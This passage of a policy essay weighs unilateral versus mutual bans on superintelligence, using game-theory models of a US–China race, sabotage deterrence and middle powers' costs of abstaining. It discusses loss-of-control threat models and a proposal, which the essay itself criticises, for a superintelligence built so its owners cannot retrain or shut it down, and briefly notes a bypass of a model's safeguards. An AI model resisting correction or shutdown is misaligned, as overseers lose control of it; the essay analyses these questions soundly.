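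Nicole Janssen co-founded the Edmonton AI firm AltaML and sits with Bengio on the council that advises the Canadian government on AI. She criticises doomsday predictions and thinks Bengio and Hinton are mainly responsible for a negative story that has left Canadians knowing little about AI and slow to adopt it. She comes closest to denying that catastrophe is a serious prospect, but in Patriquin's account she argues that talking about the danger is harmful, without addressing how large the danger is.

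Canada ranked near the bottom in a 2025 KPMG survey of AI training and literacy. But people worldwide have heard Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, so the warnings alone cannot easily explain why Canada lags behind other countries. Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to warn the public, and that businesses need trustworthy AI to grow. A government could also follow both Janssen's advice and Bourgon's by pushing firms to use today's AI while opposing superintelligence.

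Two other critics in Patriquin's column raise different concerns, neither of which contradicts a premise of the argument from danger. Benjamin Bergen, then the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, wanted Canada to own and sell more of what its researchers invent. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, said she valued Hinton's and Bengio's commitment but wanted other people to lead on other aspects of innovation.

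### What they ask of their own countries

The calls for prohibitions and pauses are mostly addressed to the whole world, or to the United States and China. The requests to individual countries are much more modest, and these would not require Canada to give up building any AI. Bourgon wanted Canadian politicians to say openly that the race is too dangerous, and suggested that the House of Commons ask the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. Krueger wanted every country, Canada included, to make slowing AI its top foreign policy priority. Bengio wants Canada to find partners and help pay for a safer kind of AI.

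Hinton lives in Toronto, but he discussed his approval system with American senators, who could impose it on most of the leading developers. Kokotajlo's group asks the US government to propose a deal to China and to slow down only if China agrees. Russell's comment on the 2025 statement does not single out a country.

None of these requests is for a country to forgo frontier AI on its own. Campaigners for a British or Canadian ban can fairly cite Hinton and Bengio on the danger and on the need for a worldwide prohibition, but not as supporters of a unilateral ban. Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Scholz of Google DeepMind are far less famous but would be better to cite for that, because they have endorsed the unilateral ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

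## If one country stops, will others win?

The main objection to a unilateral ban is that, even if superintelligence is dangerous, a ban would leave the United States less secure without reducing the danger. If the United States banned superintelligence and every American company obeyed, Chinese developers could carry on, and one of them might eventually build it first. If superintelligence gave its owner a lasting military and economic advantage, China would have that advantage. If it escaped human control, Americans would suffer along with everyone else, and the people in charge of it might have been less careful than the Americans who stopped.

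### Who makes the objection

On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, responded that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Its president, Daniel Castro, said the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. Two weeks later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country could not adopt a moratorium without losing its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said it was important to stay ahead.

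The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has published several versions of the argument. In October 2025 its writer James Pethokoukis warned that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022. Another AEI essay points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. This is a fair warning that rivals may cheat, although the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage by doing so.

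AEI does not have a single position, however. Its scholar Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if the United States wants to slow down, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China does too. Brands objects to slowing down alone, so his argument leaves room for a conditional commitment.

Castro also calls many of the worst risks speculative, but that is a separate argument and is unlikely to persuade supporters of the ban. The objection about China is harder for them to answer because someone can raise it while agreeing with everything they believe about the danger. It depends on three further claims: that others would continue, that the first to succeed would gain a great deal, and that the world would not be much safer if one country abstained.

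### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables below, each country either pauses or races, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

The usual form of the objection is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
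| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, the best result for each country is that both pause:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

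The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the deer goes hungry if the others run off after hares. Each country likewise wants to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. It is stable for both to pause or for both to race, meaning neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

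The United States gets its worst result in both games if it pauses and China does not. In the trust dilemma, though, China's best choice would be to pause too if its government could see the US ban and believed it would last. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would keep going and try to win. Someone who defends a unilateral ban by saying that others will follow is therefore assuming that the race is a trust dilemma and that the ban would be believable.

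Governments seldom know which game-theory model fits their situation, because the payoffs depend on how much they want to win and how much they fear a catastrophe.

### A model that contains both games

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either game. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, and four quantities describe their situation:

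- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead in compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing the race costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of lost control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 5 means a catastrophe is worth −5.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

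A state that loses the race to a safe winner gets a payoff of 1 − W. If W is 1, the payoff is zero, which represents complete domination by the rival.

Each state chooses to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be equally terrible for both states. A pausing state does not take this risk and moves more slowly, but it can still win.

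Depending on the numbers, the model has four possible outcomes:

- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause, because they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.
- *Trust*: both would pause if each expected the other to, but both may race out of suspicion. This is the trust dilemma.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.
- *Preemption*: both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.

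### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its speed advantage is B = 0.15/σ = 1.5, which raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, and leaves the pausing state with about 18%.

Suppose first that China pauses. If the United States also pauses, it has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If it races, it wins 82% of the time, and each win has an 85% chance of being safe and a 15% chance of causing a loss of C. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. Pausing is better if C exceeds about 1.59.

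Now suppose China races. If the United States pauses, it has an 18% chance of winning safely. Otherwise China wins, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, so pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.123C. If the United States races too, it has a 42.5% chance of winning safely, but the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins, so racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.86.

The general formulas use q, the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice:

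- If the rival pauses, pause when C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)q − 1.
- If the rival races, pause when C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

Three values of C give three different outcomes. The numbers below are what one state can expect from each combination of choices.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
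| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe Harmony |

The row for C = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma and the row for C = 4 is a trust dilemma. The two rows differ only in how bad the states think a catastrophe would be.

The threshold of 8.86 is measured on a scale where domination by the rival is zero. A government should therefore pause whatever its rival does if going from domination to catastrophe is about nine times as bad as going from victory to domination. Many people would easily accept that if the catastrophe is human extinction. Someone who sincerely believed the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" would put C below zero and race.

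Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both made the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does, even if C is zero, because the delay would hurt it less than the 15% chance of failure that comes with racing. But the laggard should race unless C is at least about 3.9.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less. With W at 0.7 and equal rivals, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. W may be lower because, as an essay in Lawfare argues, AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and weapons invented in one country have historically spread quickly to others able to build them. These points may not hold for a system that could improve itself faster than rivals could copy it, though a rival could still obtain such a system by stealing its weights.

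More uncertainty (σ) also lowers the thresholds. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how much of the race is luck, because somebody always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners.

### What happens if a pause means stopping

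The model's most important assumption is that a pausing state can still win, so what it calls a "pause" is closer to careful development than to non-pursuit. A state that banned superintelligence and kept the ban while China raced would have no chance of building it first.

That changes the worked example. If China races and the United States stops, the American result is −0.15C. If both race, it is 0.425 − 0.15C, as before. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because the world faces the same 15% risk either way. On these assumptions, a government that cared only about its own interests would never stop alone, even if the catastrophe were extinction.

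This is the objection in mathematical form, and it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer instead brought an independent 15% risk, the chance of catastrophe with two racers would be about 28%, and the United States would cut it to 15% by stopping. Stopping would then be better if C exceeded about 2.8. As with the five developers considered earlier, the risks probably overlap, so the added danger is somewhere between these two cases.

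The model is therefore a better argument for a mutual moratorium than for a unilateral ban. Even the mutual moratorium ends with somebody safely building superintelligence and benefiting from it. Two countries that agreed never to build it would forgo those benefits, so they would keep to the agreement only if they feared catastrophe more or cared less about winning.

### Other weaknesses of the model

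The 15% risk is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues defend it with expert surveys, including the one from 2023 whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, but none of these included a question about how dangerous a hurried national race would be. With a 5% risk, the two thresholds in the example become 2.9 and 5.2. One rises and the other falls, so a lower risk does not make racing more attractive in every case. This is because the model uses the same number for the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. If racers took a 5% risk but gained as much speed as before, the thresholds would be about 6.8 and 32.

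The formulas also assume that a pause works. A real government would have to verify that its rival had paused, which is difficult when the forbidden activity takes place inside ordinary data centers. On the other hand, each state in the model chooses only once, whereas in reality the United States could pause and then resume if it saw China pulling ahead. Being able to resume means it would lose less from a temporary pause, but it also makes the pause less convincing to others.

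The game has only two players, which is reasonable given how far ahead the United States and China are. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more players would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Governments are also not single players. A president who faces an election in two years may care more about a stock market boom than about a danger that might arrive in ten years.

Finally, leaders act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, the Biden administration's order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also depends on both governments being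 afraid, and little of this evidence concerns Chinese leaders, although China did sign the Bletchley declaration.

Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and other members of the institute commented on drafts. These ties matter more for the choice of assumptions than for the algebra, which readers can check. The assumption that most helps the case for a moratorium is that a pausing state can win.

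### Threatening sabotage

A country that stopped might not have to trust its rivals if it could stop them too. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed this in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. States would expect this and so would not try to build such an AI.

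The threat can work only if rivals know where the line is, each can see when somebody crosses it, and the sabotage is effective and believable. David Abecassis of MIRI has set out changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Soon after the proposal appeared, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

A training run that will produce a superintelligence looks much like one that will produce a better chatbot, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, so foreign spies have little hope of predicting it. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival to prevent an activity that seems harmless.

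They add that this could change if a state could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would therefore be most believable when carrying it out was most dangerous. A country that has renounced advanced AI may also be less able to sabotage anyone if it has stopped improving its models' ability to break into computers, as ControlAI's British draft would require.

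Still, the proposal answers part of the objection. A rival does not automatically win when other countries stop, because those countries keep their spies, armies and economic power. Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to press for a mutual deal by threatening to hold China back (Salib, 2026).

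### Is racing any safer?

Critics of a ban often compare it with an American victory in the AI race. Rendall and colleagues argue that critics should compare it with the race itself, which the United States might lose and which might lead to war or to people losing control of AI altogether.

The risk of war would come partly from uncertainty. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its military computers. A state that was falling behind might hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI to react faster. Many advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

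Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing carefully. He wrote in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety near the end of the race. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the Americans succeeded, and that an American government would want to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

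That reply is persuasive against a reckless race, but it does not show that stopping alone is better. If the United States stopped and China continued, Americans would face less risk of war over their own project but almost the same risk from China's. Rendall and colleagues, who do not recommend stopping alone, want the United States to share what it learns about controlling AI, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help whether or not China slowed down, because no state gains when its rival loses control of its AI.

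Sharing research and threatening sabotage suit different situations. If China were already racing to build superintelligence, the shared research might come too late, and the United States would have more reason to consider threats. If China were not racing, threats might start the race that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in the autumn of 2025, and Brookings notes that DeepSeek also talks about AGI. The Chinese government also wants its developers close to the frontier. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, but were considering whether to let them use Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips for advanced research.

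There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence its goal. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought those models would soon determine who ruled the world. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

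Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also planned to spend far more than Alibaba. Brookings put their combined plans for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's $53 billion over three years comes to less than $18 billion a year.

But low spending may reflect a lack of money or chips as well as a lack of ambition. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to slow China's progress, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes. Public statements are also a poor guide to secret military plans. On balance, it seems likely that some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence but that their government is not yet directing a national race towards it.

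This weakens the claim that the United States has to hurry, but most of the objection still holds. If the United States stopped, Chinese developers could overtake it just by continuing at their present speed. The Chinese government could also change its policy once it saw an opportunity, and officials who had shown little interest in superintelligence while they were behind might become interested if they were ahead.

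An American ban might not reassure Beijing either. Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that American calls to slow down and American calls to press on had the same purpose, to contain China. They were reacting to proposals from companies, and a criminal law that closed American projects would be harder to dismiss. Even so, a trust dilemma requires some trust. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down, though they believe the two have plenty to discuss. By November the governments were moving ahead with a formal dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting emergencies, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

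### How much slowing a lead can absorb

American developers would keep their lead much longer under a policy that slowed them slightly than under one that stopped them. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep advancing at their present speed. If American progress slowed by 2%, the lead would last another 25 years. It would last five years if progress slowed by 10%, and one year if it slowed by half. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in six months.

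In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the specific demands of safety campaigners would use up only 1 or 2% of it. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American laboratories' advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek. The objection that other countries will win therefore has little force against testing, reporting and similar rules. Alexander does not claim that the United States could safely stop alone, and notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

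However, the American lead is less secure than its advantage in compute suggests. The United States has several times as much compute as China but is only months ahead on most tests. Much of the extra compute goes to serving customers, and followers can learn from what the leaders have already done.

A ban on superintelligence alone would not shrink America's lead over China at first, because American companies could keep improving weaker systems. They would stop at the legal limit, and Chinese developers would reach the same point some months later. The United States could use those months to negotiate or to prepare its defences. After that, the ban would no longer keep the world from superintelligence unless China had also agreed to stop or could be forced to. The American bill's pause on other advanced AI would start shrinking the lead immediately.

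The delay could be longer than these figures suggest. The newsletter essay *America First* proposes that if American laboratories coordinated a slowdown, open models from the rest of the world would probably slow down too. The essay calls this speculation, but it is plausible, since a follower has less to copy when the leader stops publishing better models. The effect would probably be weakest near the threshold for superintelligence, when it would matter most, because by the time American companies reached that threshold, their Chinese competitors would be only a few months from having systems that could do much of the remaining research for them.

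## What a country that cannot lead gives up by abstaining

Canada or Germany could ban frontier AI tomorrow without costing the West its lead over China, so the main objection to an American ban hardly applies to them. It is tempting to go further and say that a middle power would lose nothing at all, because it would only be renouncing a race it cannot win. That argument has three premises:

1. Catching up with the leaders would cost more than a middle power can afford.
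2. A middle power can buy access to the leaders' models instead.
3. Its money would earn more in parts of the AI business where it already has an advantage.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) came close to this position in February. Leicht and Ball wrote that the race middle powers could win was to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Like the Australians who object to the cost of a national model, they did not ask any country to bind itself. A government that stays out without committing to do so can change its mind later, so a commitment might still mean giving something up, even if all three premises are true.

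### What catching up would cost

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had advised middle powers to stay out of the AI race. In June 2026 he estimated in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a developer that could match the best American ones.

| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
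|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to people, industries and regions that might object | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies outside the United States | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |

Leicht assumes the project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory already has on order. It would need less to serve customers, since it would have few at first, but perhaps more for research. It would employ seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff, many of them hired from American laboratories and compensated in cash for the shares they left behind. The $80 billion, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", would pay for things like cheaper electricity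 and grants to regions that host data centers.

He says the figures are informed guesses, and some of the smaller ones look wrong. Paying 150 researchers $5–8 million a year for four years would cost $3–5 billion, but he budgets $10 billion. His electricity budget seems too low. Data centers drawing 5.5 gigawatts around the clock use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which costs $2.9 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour, so the $3 billion he sets aside would last about a year. Neither correction changes the total much, because chips account for more than half of it.

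The total is too low if American laboratories expand faster than Leicht assumes. Buying 50% more chips would add roughly $140–150 billion. He told the interviewer Tom Reed in June that he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so by his reckoning a project that started in December 2026 would cost nearly $600 billion. The spending would continue after the fourth year unless the new developer found enough customers.

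The total could be too high if somebody discovered a cheaper way to build frontier models. If the project succeeded, its net cost would also be lower than the total, because the governments would own a valuable company.

In the Oxford blueprint for a joint project, published in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading compute cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028. That is less than a tenth of what Leicht would spend on compute, and about 4% of the total he thinks necessary. But their estimate covers only one cluster, and they note that a leading laboratory may take on several such projects a year. Leicht also counts the chips for failed experiments and for the AI agents that would do much of the work. His figure is therefore the better guide to what it costs to stay at the frontier.

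By the blueprint's own count, the coalition would need far more compute than it has. In October 2025, the clusters that Epoch AI tracks held the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Leicht's 3 million chips would be 38 times as many as those six countries had, and they are faster than the H100. The European Union's five planned gigafactories would supply about a sixth of them.

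The blueprint's talent figure is also less encouraging than it looks. The 87 of 100 leading researchers with ties outside the United States and China include people who grew up elsewhere but may have worked in California for decades. The list ranks people by citations to their papers, which is a poor measure of whether they have recently trained a frontier model. It shows whom a joint project could approach, and Leicht's $65 billion is a guess at the cost of recruiting enough such researchers.

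Still, $125 billion a year is about half a percent of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. It is more than 5% of Canada's output alone. The first premise therefore holds for almost any middle power acting alone but, at least financially, not for a large group.

Leicht expects the group not to form, because treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear business case. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that being so honest about the cost can become an argument for doing nothing. If Leicht is right, a Canadian ban would give up a share in a project that will probably never exist. A German or French ban would also disadvantage other countries, because the project would be much harder to finance without those treasuries.

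### Whether a country can count on buying access

The second premise has looked less safe since 12 June 2026. On that day the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

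Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had imposed the controls after a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

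Leicht thinks Washington acted for domestic reasons and hardly considered its allies. In one respect, that is worse for the allies than a deliberate threat, because no concession could have prevented it. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects.

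The direct harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most users could go back to what they had used the week before. The same order would do far more damage in a country whose hospitals and tax offices had relied on the model for years.

Companies also withhold models on their own initiative. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at breaking into computers and those organisations needed time to secure their software. The company later extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but the June order came less than two weeks afterwards, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie report by Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026). The report adds that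 the government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

Whether the United States keeps selling access to its AI will depend partly on what its government thinks AI is for. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), Leicht contrasted two views. If AI is like oil, the United States gains by selling as much as it can, but if AI is more like a weapon, it gains by keeping the best models at home or among trusted allies. The events of June suggest that one administration can hold both views in the same month. A middle power can therefore buy access most of the time, but nobody can guarantee it.

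### What to do when access stops

The quickest response is to switch to an older model or another company's model. That worked in June because the order covered only two models. A wider order would leave customers with no alternative among the leading American companies, which are all subject to the same government.

A country can also fall back on open-weight models, which would keep hospitals and ministries working. The government would need enough chips at home and engineers who had practised the changeover, which would cost a tiny fraction of $500 billion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that this fallback may not last. As open models become more dangerous, security agencies in the countries that make them will press developers to stop publishing new ones. Copies already downloaded would still run but fall further behind every month.

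Some countries could retaliate by withholding something the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding supplies pushes customers to find alternatives. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea fostered its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

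Finally, a country could start building its own model. Leicht guesses that a fully funded project might deploy a frontier system within two years of its launch if things went well, which would be too late to help in a cut-off of 18 days or even a year. A country therefore gives up almost nothing in a short interruption by abstaining. In a lasting one, it would have to repeal its own law before it could begin, but repeal would take much less time than finding the chips and the people. A country that has neither has little freedom to build, with or without such a law.

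### Whether specialising pays better

Building models may be a poor business even for the leaders. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of about $559 million, or 5%. Even profitable laboratories have a strong incentive to spend their earnings on the next training run to stay ahead. If competition also keeps prices low, most of the gains from AI will go to the firms that use it. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought says those firms also need factories, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

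*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on middle powers, disputes this for industries in which the best firm takes most of the market. It argues that a small lead in AI could compound quickly in those industries, so foreign firms with frontier models would beat established firms without them. Leicht partly agrees. He told Reed that a few months' head start on a new material hardly matters when any product takes 24 months to leave the production line, but that it would matter more if factories became so automated that a firm with better AI could patent first and learn from each version sooner.

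The third premise also depends on the second for some kinds of specialist. ASML can sell its machines no matter who has the best model, but a German firm that specialises in running factories with AI needs the AI, and the June order could have stopped its work. Caffarra attacks plans to specialise in using AI in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that if European industry bets on integration with American laboratories, those laboratories will end up capturing it. A middle power that plans to abstain would be safer specialising in what the laboratories have to buy than in using their products.

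The British think tank Chatham House describes a wider set of options in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). A middle power can specialise, align itself with the United States or China, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by combining several suppliers. Most of these options are compatible with non-pursuit. The Netherlands could ban frontier training and still sell as many chipmaking machines, and Japan could keep using American models while funding Japanese-language ones below the threshold. Countries could still buy chips or defend their networks together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from past cyber crises that middle powers do better jointly than alone.

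Abstaining is less compatible with aligning with a leading AI power. The United Arab Emirates secured its access to American AI partly by agreeing to host an enormous data center. A country that refused to let anyone train frontier models on its territory would have less to offer in such a deal.

### Davidson's plan: trade help for influence

Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence and the United States to become overwhelmingly rich and powerful as a result. He doubts that middle powers could catch up and does not recommend that they try. He wants them to use the fact that Washington needs allies to stay ahead of China.

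In the first stage of his plan, middle powers would make sure the United States had a lot to lose by cutting them off. They would host secure data centers in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, adopt AI widely and support American foreign policy. To make their bargaining credible, they would also be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States shut them out. Much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centers if Washington broke its promises.

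The second stage is a backup in case their economic and military power fades anyway. They would insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries.

Davidson acknowledges that the second stage would be difficult. The restriction would bind the United States only if its government could not retrain the system, switch it off or defeat it by force, and outsiders would find that very hard to verify. It would also mean deliberately building a superintelligence that its owners could no longer correct. That should alarm anyone who supports abstention because they fear loss of control, even if the system's initial instructions were good.

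The first stage is more practical. Although Davidson tells middle powers not to build frontier AI, this stage still conflicts with non-pursuit. A government that bought new shares in a frontier developer would be funding its work, and one that hosted the developer's data centers might be permitting a forbidden training run. If such a government also promised to abstain, it would have to limit its investments and write conditions into every lease, which would weaken its bargaining position.

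### How abstention fares in four possible futures

Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how much better the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives, a gap they call the frontier premium. They get four scenarios by combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium.

In *Chokepoint World*, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that nobody can easily copy, and the US government sharply restricts who may use them. Leicht's project would be worth most in this scenario, because a country without its own model has to rely on whatever it can withhold from the Americans. But superintelligence is also likely to arrive soonest here, built by people in a hurry, so the argument for joining and the argument from danger are both at their strongest.

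Judging by their names, the other three cover the remaining combinations. *Tiered Access* suggests slow progress and a large premium, with Washington selling its best models to some countries and weaker ones to others. An abstaining country would have to stay in Washington's favour. It might also lose more than expected from a permanent ban on frontier models in this case, because a four-year project has a better chance of catching a slow-moving frontier.

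*Transform or Die* suggests fast progress with a small premium. Excellent models would be available to everyone at low prices, and countries would suffer if their firms and ministries were slow to use them. A country could ban building these models at little cost, but banning their use could be ruinous. Abstaining would do little to protect anyone, because so many developers could build dangerous systems.

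The easiest case is *Adopt for Advantage*, in which progress is slow and the premium is small. A country could leave the expensive research to others, buy or download the results, and do well by using them sensibly.

A country therefore gives up little by abstaining from frontier development in the last two futures, but could give up a lot in the first two. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to look for leverage in the supply chain, which is useful in almost every scenario, and to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. A country that commits to non-pursuit can follow the first piece of advice but not the second, because the commitment is meant to close an option. A moratorium would close it less firmly than a permanent ban.

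### Danger, and dependence of another kind

A coalition of middle powers that paid for its own frontier AI project would still have to buy American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. At first it would also need American coding agents, and Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. If the United States blocked the chips, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies. That would use up the coalition's best source of leverage on protecting the project, and any member could still defect if the United States offered it a better deal.

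Critics can fairly reply that the coalition would be exchanging dependence on closed models for dependence on chip sellers. The exchange would still be worth something, because installed chips keep running after the seller cuts a country off, whereas access to a closed model ends at once. With its own model weights, the coalition could probably withstand a chip embargo for a year or more before it fell seriously behind.

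The other half of the reply, that joining the race adds to the danger, is harder to answer. In the earlier example of five developers, each with an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, a sixth would raise the total risk from 22.6% to 26.5%. The true increase would probably be smaller, because Leicht wants the project to copy existing methods and hire people who know the American laboratories' secrets, so it would share many of those laboratories' weaknesses. Davidson lists more intense racing among the drawbacks of a world with more strong competitors, and says that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

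Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to be one of their project's goals. The project would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, and several governments would be watching it. But those governments would have paid to catch up, and a director who asked them for an extra year of safety tests would be asking them to fall behind again. A joint project might well be more careful than the companies it was trying to catch, but it would reduce the total risk only if it were much more careful or made the others much more careful.

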